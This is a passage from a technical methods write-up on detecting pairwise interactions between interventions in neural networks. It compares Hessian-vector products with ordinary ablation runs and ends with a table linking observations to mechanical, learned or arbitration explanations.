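Methods without pair terms never reached an R² of 0.5, however well they estimated the single effects. HVPs needed fewer measurements because each one returns 64 numbers, while an ordinary run returns one. Finding the right pairs was easier than predicting their effects. When Erramilli added noise to the ordinary runs, the method often still identified the pairs even when its predictions were poor.

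The system was ideal for HVPs because Erramilli built its response to have constant curvature and few terms mattered. Both assumptions can fail in a real network. For a ReLU whose input starts at −3, the second derivative is zero, so an HVP predicts no interaction between two additions of 2, although I is +1. The estimate would probably also be far too small for the DNABERT-2 pair, whose interaction appears mostly near full ablation. HVPs are therefore most useful for choosing which pairs to test with the usual four runs, as long as the experimenter also tests a random sample of the pairs with low estimates.

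### Which observations favour which explanation

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction appears on probability but not on the logit difference | Mechanical | Drives can have additive effects on the logit difference |
| I falls within the range for matched, unrelated pairs | Mechanical | A small learned interaction can hide in that range |
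| One curve over an additive score predicts held-out combinations | Mechanical | A learned gate that multiplies signals can fit equally well |
| I falls outside the matched range, and the components serve the same kind of outcome | Learned within one task | Unusual angles or an unmatched property can also produce outliers |
| A pair term disappears when the model includes a feature that detects the combination | Learned within one task | The feature's role needs a separate test |
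| One intervention reverses the sign of the other's effect | None by itself | Normalization alone can cause a reversal |
| Interactions are equally large in networks trained on one objective and on two | Mechanical or learned within one task | Arbitration can leave I at zero |
| Interactions are larger only in networks trained to vary the weights of two objectives | Arbitration | The networks may not have learned separate drives |
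| Changing a state that depends on the strengths of two verified drives, while holding those strengths fixed, changes how much each drive counts | Arbitration | The state must not merely record or shift the decision |
| The effects add exactly | None by itself | Subtraction and some forms of arbitration give the same outcomes |
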